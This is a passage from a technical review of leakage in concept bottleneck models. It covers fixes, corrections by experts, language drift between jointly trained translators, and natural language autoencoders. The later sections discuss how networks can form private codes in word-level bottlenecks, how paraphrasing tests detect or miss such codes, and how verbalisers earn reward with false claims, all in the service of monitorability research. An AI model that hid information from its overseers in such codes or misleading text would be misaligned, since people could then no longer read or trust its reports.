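The tree loses no accuracy here compared with the flat model, and it uses far fewer concepts per class, such as 7 instead of about 57 on CIFAR-10. The meaning of the concepts matters more in the tree, where replacing random phrases with real concepts adds 15 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with less than 2 in the flat model. But random phrases still give 76.5% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, meaningful concepts add only 6 points.

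Much of the protection comes from giving each decision fewer concepts. When Wang and Paschke gave every decision point as many random concepts as the whole flat model had, the two designs had nearly the same accuracy. Limiting the number of concepts in a flat model also made random phrases less useful, but it could not keep vehicle concepts out of decisions about animals.

The tree suits only tasks whose classes form a sensible hierarchy. Deeper trees isolate concepts better but lose accuracy, because each decision uses fewer concepts and errors accumulate. The concepts are also still poorly grounded in the images. In one example, the evidence for a belted kingfisher included "orange streaks" that were not in the photograph.

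### Whether a non-linear layer restores the bottleneck

For models built on frozen encoders, *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, by Tapli and colleagues, addresses the weakness that Srivastava and colleagues proved for random concepts. When both layers are linear, the concept layer W_c and the label predictor W_f collapse into a single layer acting on the image features z:

```
ŷ  =  W_f ( W_c z )  =  ( W_f W_c ) z  =  W z
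```

In this design, random strings and terms from Roman law both gave more than 85% accuracy on ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 classes.

Tapli and colleagues put a non-linear step inside the concept predictor so that the two layers no longer collapse into one. Accuracy on ImageNet100 with random strings as concept names then dropped by about 25 points, but stayed far above the 1% expected from guessing. The change makes concept names matter more but doesn't stop leakage. Koh and colleagues' knee and bird models also leaked, even though their concept predictors were already deep and non-linear.

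The non-linear step also lowers accuracy when the concepts are relevant. The model reached 82.3%, against 91.3% for a linear classifier on the same image features. Training the label predictor to imitate that classifier's outputs (distillation) raised the model's accuracy to 85.5%. This step doesn't change the concept scores, so the label predictor must be making better use of information already in them. Tapli and colleagues don't establish how much of that information is leakage, and say that distilled models still need to be checked for it.

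They also propose a way to reject a poor concept list before training. For each image, they take the 100 concepts with the highest similarity scores, convert the scores to probabilities and compute the entropy, which can be at most 4.61 nats. A low value means that a few concepts stand out. On ImageNet100, the entropy was 3.66 for relevant concepts, 4.50 for Roman law and 4.57 for random strings. On birds, the values were closer, at 4.31 for relevant concepts and 4.49 for Roman law. Researchers can use this measure to detect an unsuitable list, but not to determine what a trained model does with a suitable one.

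### Comparing the fixes

The accuracies above come from different datasets, encoders and concept lists, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The table compares each method's drawbacks and the leakage that can remain.

| Method | Main cost | Leakage that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Hard autoregressive concepts | about five times the training time on birds | errors that follow the label; patterns across many yes/no answers |
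| Side channel | part of the prediction has no named explanation | unnamed units may duplicate named concepts |
| SupCBM | someone must link concepts to classes in advance | concepts that stand for a class |
| Minimal Concept Bottleneck Models | lower accuracy if the concept list is incomplete | information in real uncertainty |
| Leakage loss and KAN | larger concept errors than independent training | small hints spread over many scores |
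| GlanceNets | annotations; no answer for unfamiliar inputs | whatever imperfect alignment lets through |
| Trees with restricted soft scores | 8 points on birds compared with an unrestricted tree | visible leakage in extended leaves; errors in yes/no answers |
| Concept Flow Models | classes must form a hierarchy | random concepts remain useful |
| Non-linear concept layer | 9 points on ImageNet100, or 6 with distillation | random concepts remain useful |

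Few of these results show whether a fix stops joint training from creating a code. The most direct evidence is for the leakage loss, because Moreau and colleagues compared jointly trained models with and without it. The penalty in Minimal Concept Bottleneck Models also acts during training and should work, given the arithmetic above. Ragkousis and Parbhoo analyse joint models only after training, so they reveal a code but don't prevent it. The hard models of Havasi and colleagues avoid the problem because the label loss doesn't affect the named concepts. In Concept Flow Models and the non-linear design, the label loss doesn't change the concept scores either.

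Independent checks are also rare. Ragkousis and Parbhoo measure leakage by the splits in their own trees, and Wang and Paschke measure it by the gain over random concepts, a score they introduced. Havasi and colleagues and Moreau and colleagues tested their methods with corrected predictions, which is more convincing because neither method trains on them.

Other researchers have tested hard concepts more thoroughly than any other fix, though not in their autoregressive form. As described earlier, their results conflict on whether hard concepts leak.

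## Can some leakage be harmless or even necessary?

If a concept list is incomplete, blocking leakage also blocks information the model needs for its task. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore argues that researchers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. He accepts that leakage can do harm, but thinks a well-trained model can use information from outside its concepts and still respond properly when a person corrects those concepts.

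He uses "leakage" broadly, to include information in the unnamed units of a side channel even if every named score contains only its own concept. Much of what he defends is therefore an open side channel, which is easier to defend than extra information hidden in a score called "bone spur".

### What a short concept list costs

Suppose a knee's grade runs from 0 to 3, where a bone spur adds 2 points and a narrowed joint space adds 1. Half the knees have a spur, half have narrowing, and the two are independent. If only the spur is on the concept list, a model that predicts the grade from the spur alone can get at most half of the grades right. Even a perfect spur score lacks one bit of information about the grade that the x-ray contains, so I(Y;X|C) = 1.

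In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) trained models on full concept lists and on random subsets of them. The table gives the models' task accuracy.

| Model | Birds, all concepts | Birds, a quarter of them | Animals, all concepts | Animals, a tenth of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bottleneck | 71.2% | 71.4% | 89.2% | 89.3% |
| Ordinary bottleneck, joint | 71.0% | 56.5% | 87.5% | 76.3% |
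| Hybrid | 73.7% | 72.1% | 88.2% | 89.4% |
| Concept embedding | 76.7% | 74.4% | 91.1% | 90.1% |

The ordinary bottleneck is nearly as accurate as a network without a bottleneck when it has a full list of concepts. It falls 13 to 15 points behind when the list is short, although joint training and soft concepts allow it to leak information through its scores. The hybrid and concept embedding models, which have more room for unnamed information, lose little or no accuracy.

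A longer list of concepts would help, but annotation is expensive, and it's hard to predict which concepts a task will need. Models whose concepts come from a language model still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks, according to Espinosa Zarlenga, and specialised fields may have no suitable language model. He also assumes, citing surveys, that users won't accept much lower accuracy in exchange for interpretability. That won't hold everywhere, and a hospital that has to justify every grade, for example, might prefer the less accurate model.

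### Sufficiency and localisation

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. He splits each concept's representation Ĉᵢ into a part C̄ᵢ that a correction changes and a remainder Rᵢ that it does not change. In a hybrid model, C̄ᵢ is the named score and Rᵢ is the set of free, unnamed units.

```
Sufficiency:     I(Y; R | C)             ≈   I(Y; X | C)

Localisation:    I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ)      ≈   I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ)
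```

R is all the remainders together, and the subscript −i means every concept except i. Sufficiency requires the remainders to hold all the information about the label that is in the input but not in the concepts. Localisation requires each named part to add as much information about the label as its true concept would.

In the knee example, a free unit that encodes narrowing meets both conditions. It supplies the missing bit, and the spur score still adds one bit of its own. A free unit that encodes the whole grade would also be sufficient, but localisation would fail because the spur score would add nothing. The label predictor could then make its prediction without the spur score, in which case correcting that score would not change the predicted grade.

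Localisation is a weak requirement when concepts overlap. If 111 bird concepts already identify the species, the true value of the remaining one adds no information, so a score can meet the requirement even if the model never uses it.

Both conditions describe the information in the representations, not how the label predictor uses it. Espinosa Zarlenga himself says they don't guarantee that corrections will be useful. Hybrid models keep their named and unnamed units separate, but those trained with only the usual joint loss have responded badly to corrections.

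### Training on corrected concepts

To encourage benign leakage, he adds the second label loss described earlier, computed with all the true concepts, and calls it the intervention loss:

```
L_int  =  average of  L_Y( f(C, R), y )
```

With the best possible f, this loss equals H(Y|C,R), or H(Y|C) − I(Y;R|C). H(Y|C) depends only on the data, so the concept predictor can lower the loss only by raising I(Y;R|C), as sufficiency requires. The proof assumes that a correction changes only the named part and that f can represent the right probabilities.

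There is no such proof for localisation. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesises that networks tend to learn simple solutions, so if f already receives the true spur value, the free units should supply only the narrowing and not encode the spur again. To test this, he trained a network with no concept loss and overwrote 22 of its units with the true values of bird concepts when computing the intervention loss. The units came to predict those concepts with a mean AUC of 0.81, and correcting them improved the network's answers. This is probably because the same f has to work with both the original and the overwritten values, so the ordinary label loss pushes the original values towards those f has learned to use.

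RandInt, the random correction used to train concept embedding models, gives a similar incentive. It typically corrects each concept with a probability of 0.25. Espinosa Zarlenga treats this as an approximation of the intervention loss, but it seems a loose one. With 112 bird concepts, RandInt corrects about 28 at a time and almost never all of them. Concept embedding models trained without RandInt gained nothing from corrections with the short bird list and very little with the full one. Adding the intervention loss made corrections work with the short list and increased training time by about 10%. It also worked in large hybrid models, where RandInt had not.

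The leaked information also has to be stored where corrections don't overwrite it. On the animal data with nine of 85 concepts, Espinosa Zarlenga added the intervention loss to joint models that could leak only through their named scores. These models were more accurate than independent models before any correction, but their accuracy dropped as corrections erased the leaked information.

### A leaky model compared with a clean one

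His main example is the hybrid bird model with 22 named concepts and 500 free units. He compares it with an independent model, which he treats as a baseline with very little leakage.

| Measure | Hybrid with intervention loss | Independent |
|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | 73.3% | 47.6% |
| Mean concept AUC | 0.937 | 0.939 |
| Top-five weights shared with an independent model | 4.31 | 4.45 |

For the last row, he took the five units with the largest weights for each species in two linear label predictors and counted how many appeared in both. Two independent models with different random starts share 4.45. The hybrid model shares almost as many with an independent model, although its five are drawn from 522 units. Without the intervention loss, a hybrid model shares only 2.01. Corrections also helped the hybrid model more, and after several corrections it was more accurate than the independent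 model with every concept corrected.

Missing concepts probably don't explain the whole accuracy gap. Parisini and colleagues also kept 22 bird concepts in their experiment, and a label predictor given the true values of those concepts reached about 84% accuracy. If the 22 concepts here are as informative, most of the independent model's errors come from wrongly predicted concepts. The free units would then be making up for poor concept predictions as well as missing concepts, and better concept predictors could close some of the gap without leakage.

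### Whether users can see the model's reasons

Critics of leakage object that a person who reads the concept scores can no longer tell why the model gave its answer. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model with an incomplete concept list can fully explain its predictions, and that a partial explanation is still useful. But explaining a model's answer is different from explaining the bird's species. The independent model can't explain everything that makes a bird a certain species, but a reader can reproduce its answer, even a wrong one, from 22 visible scores and a table of weights. To reproduce the hybrid model's answer, the reader would also need the values of 500 unnamed units.

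The overlap in weights doesn't settle this either. Five named concepts with a weight of 1 each can add at most 5 to a species' total, while 500 free units with a weight of 0.05 each and values near 1 can add 25. So both models could have the same top five weights even if the free units determined most of the hybrid model's answers.

Espinosa Zarlenga also considers claims about lost interpretability unfalsifiable unless critics define interpretability. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, offer a testable definition. They separate the readability of the inputs from the readability of the rule that combines them. A linear label predictor that puts all its weight on one free unit has a perfectly readable rule, but the user learns nothing from it.

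To measure how far a model depends on unreadable inputs, they replace the side channel's output with a value that doesn't depend on the image and check whether the prediction changes:

```
Sidechannel Independence Score  =  share of inputs whose prediction stays the same
```

A score of 60% means switching off the side channel changes 40% of the answers. With 1,000 test images, the formula that Debot and Marra use gives a margin of error of about 4 percentage points at 95% confidence, not the 2 they state.

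Espinosa Zarlenga reports no such score for his hybrid model. If fixing its free units lowered the model's accuracy to that of the independent model, at least 26% of its predictions would change, so its score could be at most about 74%.

Debot and Marra point out that a model can respond well to corrections and still rely heavily on its side channel, so the correction results are weaker evidence that users can see the model's reasons. They make a similar objection to Havasi and colleagues' completeness score. That score can be perfect when the free units only repeat what the concepts contain, even if the model takes its whole answer from those units.

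In their tests, models trained only for accuracy relied substantially on the side channel, even when they didn't need it. One task was to add two handwritten digits, with each digit's identity as a concept. Models that could have computed the sum from these concepts alone still used the side channel.

Debot and Marra then added a training penalty for any difference between the predictions with and without the side channel. On the digit task, models with a neural network as label predictor stopped using the side channel and stayed accurate. Models with a linear label predictor could be accurate or independent of the side channel, but not both, because a linear rule couldn't compute the sum. Making the label predictor easier to interpret can therefore make a model rely more on the uninterpretable units in its side channel.

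The penalty can have little effect on accuracy. On CelebA, whose concepts don't suffice for the task, the most accurate linear model with the penalty reached 84.75%, against 84.94% for the best one without it. When predicting whether a face looked young, the penalised model's large weights were on concepts such as grey hair, while many of the other model's largest weights were on unnamed units. The penalty also made corrections more effective. But stronger penalties reduce accuracy more, so a developer has to decide how much accuracy to give up.

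### A correction that makes a right answer wrong

*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) proves that sufficiency and localisation don't prevent harmful corrections. Its co-authors include Banerji, who helped develop the CTL and ICL leakage scores, and Espinosa Zarlenga.

This can happen in a variation on the knee example, where the spur score is wrong for 10% of knees, equally often in each group. One free unit encodes narrowing correctly, and another is a flag that turns on exactly when the spur score is wrong. The label predictor has learned to reverse the spur score whenever the flag is on, so every grade is right.

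| True spur | Predicted spur | Flag | Share of knees | Spur used for the grade | Same, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | off | 45% | yes | yes |
| yes | no | on | 5% | yes | no |
| no | yes | on | 5% | no | yes |
| no | no | off | 45% | no | no |

A radiologist now corrects every wrong spur score. The flag comes from the x-ray, so it stays on, and the label predictor reverses the corrected scores. Accuracy falls from 100% to 90% because each correction makes a correct grade wrong.

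Both conditions hold exactly. Once the true spur is known, the free units supply the one missing bit, the narrowing, so they are sufficient. Once the free units are known, the spur score supplies one bit about the grade, just as the true spur does, so localisation holds. But the label predictor's input doesn't show whether a person has corrected the score. When the flag is on, an uncorrected "spur: yes" means there is no spur and a corrected one means there is, so no fixed rule can interpret both correctly.

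The proof by Verghese and colleagues uses a less obvious arrangement. In the knee example, a spur adds 1 to the label and narrowing adds a larger number, b. The free unit records whether the narrowing differs from the *predicted* spur, and the label predictor infers the narrowing by comparing the two. If the spur score is wrong, the label is off by 1. If someone corrects the score, the free unit still reflects the old one, so the label predictor gets the spur right but the narrowing wrong, and the label is off by b.

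With a 1% error rate and b = 10, the corrections raise the mean squared error from 0.01 to 1, even though localisation holds exactly and sufficiency falls short by only 0.08 bits. The harm has no upper limit, because b can be any size. However, only the size of the errors grows, since 1% of answers are wrong both before and after the corrections. In the flag example, the harm has a limit, but accuracy does fall.

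The theorem shows that "benign" is a misleading name for leakage that meets the conditions. It doesn't refute Espinosa Zarlenga's main argument, because he had already said that the conditions alone weren't enough. The intervention loss would detect the faulty flag, because it measures errors after correction. But it measures them only when every concept has been corrected, and people rarely correct them all.

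### Harm from correcting only some concepts

A partial correction can do harm even when a full one would help. This can happen without any leakage if two errors had cancelled out. Suppose a grade counts how many signs of arthritis are present. A knee has a spur and no narrowing, but the model predicts narrowing and no spur, so its grade of 1 is still correct. If a radiologist adds the spur, the grade becomes 2, which is wrong until she also removes the narrowing.

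To discourage such steps, Verghese and colleagues propose a monotonic loss. During training it picks a random set S of concepts to correct, then corrects one more concept, i, and penalises any rise in the label loss:

```
L_mono  =  average of  max( 0,  label loss with S and i corrected  −  label loss with S corrected )
```

The gradient of this loss reaches the free units and the label predictor but not the concept scores. Otherwise, the model could lower the penalty by distorting its concept predictions.

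The synthetic data had five named concepts, so every order of correction could be tested. Without the intervention loss or the monotonic loss, 84% of orders passed through a harmful state, where the average label loss was higher than before any correction. The intervention loss made full correction helpful on average, but some partial corrections were still harmful. Adding the monotonic loss reduced the largest harm from partial correction by up to 99.7%. On its own, the monotonic loss was less effective at preventing harm from full correction, so the two losses complement each other.

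For the bird data, they drew up 80 lists of 50 attributes each, using what annotators recorded for each photograph. Their hybrid models had 32 free units and received image features from a frozen CLIP encoder. They used the same 512 random orders of correction for each model.

| Measure | Intervention loss | Intervention and monotonic losses |
|---|---|---|
| Orders that pass through a harmful state | 91.2% | 51.4% |
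| Largest rise in label loss, averaged over models | 0.0054 | 0.0004 |
| Task accuracy | 78.2% | 78.1% |
| Mean squared concept error | 0.156 | 0.146 |

The 91.2% figure makes the harm seem greater than it is, because an order counts as harmful if the average label loss rises by more than a hundred-millionth at any point along the way. A rise of 0.0054 typically lowers the probability given to the correct species by about 0.5%. But the losses are averaged over all the test photographs, so they can hide larger harm to individual predictions.

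The benefit of correction is just as small. With the intervention loss alone, correcting all 50 concepts lowered the label loss by 0.0019, and without it, full correction raised the loss by 0.0198. The label predictions apparently depend almost entirely on the free units and image features. In the audit by Saralajew and colleagues, annotators' concepts for single photographs identified the species poorly, so these concepts may add little to a model that is already 78% accurate. Espinosa Zarlenga saw much larger gains from correction, but his 22 concepts had species-level labels, which reveal far more about the species.

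The monotonic loss can favor label predictors that rely less on the named concepts. A predictor that doesn't use them at all has a monotonic loss of zero, because no correction changes its output. In the example with two cancelling errors, even a perfect label predictor would be penalized, and it could reduce the penalty by relying less on the concepts. The intervention loss discourages this only if the concepts contain information the free units lack. A developer who uses both losses should therefore also measure how much the model depends on its side channel.

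Concept error was 0.141 with neither loss and higher with either combination in the table. Verghese and colleagues also warn that random orders of correction may not match how people choose concepts to check, and that some intermediate states are implausible. For example, correcting one wing colour at a time can leave a bird with two wing colours. More harm occurred when the concept list left more of the label unexplained, which is also when the case for leakage is strongest.

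### Leakage poisoning

Side channels are also risky when inputs differ from the training data. A radiologist may be able to read a grainy x-ray that confuses the network. She can correct every named concept, but the side channel still contains what the network computed from the grainy image. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call the resulting errors leakage poisoning.

The bird models were tested on clean photographs and on photographs with random black and white specks. The models in the table had the full concept list. A post-hoc bottleneck is built on the features of an already trained network.

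| Model | Clean, predicted concepts | Clean, all corrected | Noisy, predicted concepts | Noisy, all corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck, joint | 71.0% | 98.0% | 14.4% | 98.0% |
| Post-hoc bottleneck | 69.0% | 83.5% | 3.8% | 83.8% |
| Post-hoc bottleneck with side channel | 71.8% | 88.1% | 4.3% | 50.3% |

Noise ruins every model's uncorrected predictions. Full correction completely restores the ordinary bottleneck's accuracy, because its label predictor then receives only the corrected values. The side channel raises the post-hoc model's corrected accuracy by about 5 points on clean photographs but lowers it by more than 33 points on noisy ones.

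In his later defence of leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga accepts such safety concerns as legitimate and doesn't try to rebut them, but he argues that shortcut learning, in which a model relies on misleading cues, is a general problem of neural networks. The failure of corrections in noise is more specific, because it appears in the post-hoc model only after the side channel is added.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose a minimum standard for corrections on any kind of input. After a person corrects some concepts, the model should be at least as accurate as the best classifier that sees only the true values of those concepts. A side channel makes this hard to guarantee, because it must keep passing on information from the image after a correction, and that information may be corrupted.

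Their remedy, MixCEM, is a concept embedding model that reduces its use of leaked information when it is unsure of a concept. Each concept has one fixed vector for "present" and one for "absent", shared by all images. To each of these the model adds a vector computed from the image, scaled by its confidence:

```
vector  =  fixed vector  +  (1 − H(p̂)) × vector computed from the image
```

H(p̂) is the entropy of the predicted concept in bits. At a probability of 0.5, the entropy is 1 and the image's contribution disappears, while at 0.95 about 71% of it remains. Training also drops image vectors at random and adds a label loss computed from only the fixed vectors and true concepts. This loss is a stricter form of the intervention loss.

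With the short bird list, MixCEM was 74.5% accurate on clean photographs, about the same as a concept embedding model. On noisy inputs, it gained much more from corrections than other models that cope with short lists, and it also had an advantage on blurred and downsampled images. On Koh and colleagues' bird images with changed backgrounds, MixCEM was more than 10 points more accurate than a concept embedding model trained specifically to respond to corrections, when both used the short list and all concepts were corrected.

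The safeguard depends on the network assigning low confidence to its wrong predictions. If a grainy x-ray leads it to a wrong but high-confidence prediction about a spur, most of the corrupted information still gets through. With short concept lists, corrections didn't always bring MixCEM's accuracy on noisy images back to its level on clean ones. If the image is too poor for the expert to recognise a concept, she can't enter the correct value.

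## Does the same happen when the bottleneck is made of words?

Two networks that train together on a task through a text bottleneck can change what the words stand for, even though the words already have meanings that any English speaker knows and a sentence has no decimals to hide a code in. Researchers reported this before anyone had shown leakage in concept scores.

### Translators whose English drifted

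In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) connected two translation networks. The first turns French into English, and the second turns that English into German. Each network first learned its own language pair from transcripts of talks. They then trained together on image captions, with the first network receiving this reward for its English message:

```
reward  =  log p( correct German caption | English message )
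```

The second network computes this probability and learns to raise it. Training doesn't use the correct English captions, so it is like joint training of a concept bottleneck with λ = 0. Lee and colleagues used the captions only to measure how far the messages had drifted. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training on the captions | English message | German output |
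|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| German network only | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Both networks | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Both, with a reward for matching the image | 14.2 | 26.2 |
| Both, with a reward for likely English | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| Both, with both rewards | 23.7 | 27.9 |

Joint training raised the German score by 8.2 points and more than halved the English score. Training the German network alone gained 6.1 of those points, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the drift. The remaining 2.1 points are not much larger than the variation between runs.

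The drifted messages were repetitive and ungrammatical, but the German network could often still translate them. For a caption about a child sitting on a rock, the message began "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken", and the German output correctly described a child on a rock. In one model, "punk" appeared in the messages for 15 of the 35 captions whose English reference contained "child". No training text linked the two words, so the networks must have developed this private code, made of whole words rather than decimals, while training together.

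A separate language model supplied the reward for likely English, which improved the form of the messages more than their meaning. Messages trained with this reward alone were slightly more probable as English than those trained with both this reward and the image reward, but they matched the reference captions less well. The image reward works more like a concept loss, because it ties the message to what the picture shows.

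Unlike most fixes for leakage in concept scores, these rewards improved both the readable layer and the final output. But they also added outside knowledge, from the language model's training text and from the images, so the results don't prove that a layer can be made readable without making the output worse. A network trained to translate French captions directly into German still did better, with a score of 30.7.

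Later papers found the same problem and tried other remedies. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020) describes how agents adapt to each other and develop a task-specific protocol. Its remedy, inspired by how human languages pass between generations, alternates training on the task with supervised learning. *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (2020) continues this approach.

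In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) had a language model write candidate sentences and used the task reward to rank them. This worked better than the alternatives for communicating with people in a game about describing images. Ranking keeps the sentences ordinary, but a choice between "child" and "kid" could still carry a signal that isn't part of either word's meaning.

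### Concept layers in language models

Language models can also have a layer of named concept scores, like the ones in image models. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) built such models for classifying text. ChatGPT lists concepts for each class, and a separate model scores every training text by its similarity to each concept. The language model and concept layer learn to reproduce these scores. A sparse linear predictor then learns to predict the label from the concept layer's outputs. Because this predictor is trained separately, no gradient from the label loss reaches the concepts.

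The label reaches them through the training targets instead. Before training the concept layer, Sun and colleagues "correct" the similarity scores:

```
target for concept i  =  similarity score,  if positive and concept i

belongs to the text's class
                         0,                 otherwise
```

A positive film review might complain about wooden acting. If "wooden acting" is on the list for negative reviews, its target is zero, even though the review mentions it. The network has no label for a new review, so it has to infer the class to predict the corrected scores. This resembles the flaw that let "bird pizza" stand for a species in VLG-CBM.

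The correction raised average accuracy on four datasets from 92.9% to 96.5%, almost matching an ordinary fine-tuned model's 96.7%. Some of that gain may come from removing real scoring errors, but some probably comes from encoding the class in the concept scores. Sun and colleagues also asked people whether the texts that activated a unit most strongly matched its concept. That check can't reveal the problem in the film example, because a review whose "wooden acting" score was set to zero won't be among the texts shown.

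When a model generates text, the concepts come before the words, and the user wants to set those concepts. *The Illusion of Control* (2026) studies a generator trained on concept codes computed from real texts. At generation time there is no text to encode, so one option is to work backwards from a classifier to a code that it labels, say, "positive". This method fails silently. Evidently, a code can get the right label from the classifier and still not work for the generator, much as the true value of a concept can cause errors in a label predictor trained on leaky scores.

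Newer models apply concept layers to general text. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* has about 33,000 supervised concepts, about 100,000 that the model discovers for itself, and a residual for everything else. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, mentioned earlier, has the same layout, and its notation shows how the residual works. If h is the model's hidden state at some point in the text, the next stage receives

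```
h̄  =  known part + unknown part + residual

residual  =  h − known part − unknown part
```

With the residual present, h̄ equals h whatever the concept scores are, so the language-modelling loss is the same for good and bad concepts. Training therefore applies dropout to the residual, so that the model sometimes has to predict from the concepts alone. This pushes the known scores to be useful for prediction, but it can also push them to encode extra information, unless training blocks the loss's gradient to those scores.

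The residual also matters when a person edits a concept. If someone removed "legal advice" from the known part and the model then recomputed the residual, the residual would restore what the edit removed. The edit can work only if the residual stays fixed, and even then the unknown concepts may carry some of the same information.

Because the path from the concepts to the output is linear, Guide Labs can divide every prediction exactly into contributions from the concepts. But a contribution labelled "legal advice" is informative only if the concept's score measures legal advice. Correcting the known concepts and switching off the rest, as in the earlier tests of image models, would help check this.

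### Concepts trained by how well another model can use them

Some systems use a bottleneck to explain a model that already exists. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) read the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model, and pass it to a second model through a short list of concepts. An encoder scores 32,768 concepts at each token (a word or part of a word) and keeps the 16 highest. The decoder, an adapted copy of Llama, predicts the next 16 tokens of the text from these scores. The encoder and decoder train together only on this task, with a small additional loss that keeps concepts from falling out of use.

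No loss depends on what a concept means. After training, an automated system writes a description of each concept from the passages that activate it most. The choice of 16 concepts from 32,768 can carry up to about 196 bits per token, and the strength of each concept can carry more. The chosen concepts can therefore carry a lot of information that isn't in their short descriptions.

A concept's description can differ from its use. In one example, Llama had a hidden instruction saying that the user had "male-pattern genetic predispositions", and the user then asked about hormonal imbalances. The concepts that helped the decoder identify the user as male included one described as the token "Jeff" and another as the name "Luis", though neither name appeared in the conversation. The descriptions don't mention being male, but a reader might guess that meaning from the names.

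Huang and colleagues scored the descriptions by how well another model could use them to predict when each concept would be active. The scores improved with training up to about 72 million tokens and then began to level off, while the decoder's predictions kept improving. Sparse autoencoders, which learn concepts by reconstructing the activity itself, eventually scored higher if they could use 50 concepts at a time.

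Joint training made the concepts more useful to the decoder. When the encoder was a frozen sparse autoencoder, the decoder was poor at answering questions about what Llama had assumed about a user. Joint training may find better concepts, create a code the decoder has learned to read, or both. In another test, the researchers added the direction for a concept such as "oceans" to Llama's activity. The jointly trained decoder named the added concept more often than Llama did. But the autoencoder's descriptions were more often directly relevant to the added concept than those of the jointly trained concepts.

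Researchers can use the concepts to check the decoder's answers. When asked why Llama refuses harmful requests, the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. A concept whose description includes "legal or formal contexts" was among the most active in 48 of 50 cases. However, that description also mentions full stops, so the concept might be active on most prompts. A comparison with harmless requests would show whether it is.

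The evidence is better for a common arithmetic error, in which Llama ranks 9.11 above 9.9. Date concepts were active in over 90% of such cases, and earlier research found that suppressing date-related neurons corrects the error. That finding doesn't depend on the decoder or the descriptions.

### Turning activity into English

A natural language autoencoder replaces the list of concepts with a paragraph. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. A verbaliser V receives the activity h at one token and writes a few short passages of English. A reconstructor R sees only that text and tries to recover h. They train together to minimise

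```
average of  ‖ h − R(V(h)) ‖²
```

V learns by reinforcement learning, with R's accuracy as its reward. Like the reward in the translation game, this reward doesn't require the text to be readable or true. The text stays in English because both networks first learn from summaries written by Claude, Anthropic's language model, and a penalty then discourages V from moving far from that style.

In early experiments without the summaries, some runs produced garbled text while their reconstructions improved, another case of language drift. With the summaries, the text stayed readable as the share of variance that R recovered rose from 0.3–0.4 to 0.6–0.8, although the writing steadily got worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that with enough training pressure the text would probably turn into a private code, but they haven't seen this happen.

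The verbaliser's text also reflects the model's activity rather than just restating the input. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this with three versions of a model, each trained to hint at a different secret word without saying it. All three received the same input, and the verbaliser had trained only on the original model. The verbaliser still gave a different answer for each version, so the differences must have come from the activity.

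### Rewording the text

If a code depends on the exact wording of a text, rewording the text should destroy it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the verbaliser's text, shuffled its bullet points and translated it into French before giving it to the reconstructor. Each change lowered reconstruction accuracy only slightly, and the drop didn't grow as training went on. Short summaries and rewrites that removed contradictions lowered accuracy much more, but they also removed content.

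In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) ran a similar test on a released autoencoder for a smaller model. A language model that hadn't been trained with the autoencoder reworded the text. The typical rewording moved the reconstruction only 2.1% as far as switching to the text for a different conversation would. About 5% of the rewordings moved it more than 25% as far, even though a language-model judge had found no change in meaning. The reconstruction may therefore depend on the exact wording of a few texts, and a reader couldn't tell which ones.

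Shuffling all the words changed the reconstruction by 15.2% on the same scale. Denamganaï takes this as a sign that any private convention involves word order. But word order carries meaning in ordinary English too, so a reader using only the plain meaning of the text would also lose information when the words are shuffled.

Paraphrasing can only detect codes that depend on the wording. If the verbaliser always mentioned a king when the activity concerned taxes, a good paraphrase would still mention a king, and the reconstructor could still infer that the activity concerned taxes. The text would pass the test even though it would mislead anyone who took it literally.

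### False claims that help reconstruction

Something milder than the king example happens with words. Given a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser may name a particular source that the text doesn't mention, which is false but still points the reconstructor towards Korean history. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time, removing true claims hurt reconstruction most, and removing false but related claims hurt it more than removing unrelated ones. Both trends were noisy. So a false claim can earn part of the reward by being close to the subject. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training.

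*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes the general objection that a successful reconstruction shows that a text contains enough information to identify the activity, not that it describes the activity correctly. Denamganaï's main experiment supports this objection. It tested whether changing one claim in a text, for example from "trademark" to "copyright", moved the reconstructor's output further from the original activity.

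| Change to the text | Average increase in reconstruction error |
|---|---|
| One claim replaced with a false one | 0.06° |
| Light rewording, same claims | 1.78° |
| Text for a different conversation | 23.86° |

A true text in new words thus disturbed the reconstruction more than a false one in nearly the same words. The original text gave a better reconstruction than texts from other conversations in all 320 comparisons, but it did better than versions with one false claim only 60.2% of the time. With 35 conversations, that isn't clearly better than the 50% expected by chance.

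The experiment treats every claim in the original text as true. Since these texts often contain false claims, some of the changes probably replaced one false claim with another, leaving the original no more accurate than the changed version. The 60.2% may therefore understate how well the reconstructor can recognise true claims. The tested claims are also about the conversation, so anyone can check them, whereas people mostly use these tools to learn things that the conversation doesn't show.

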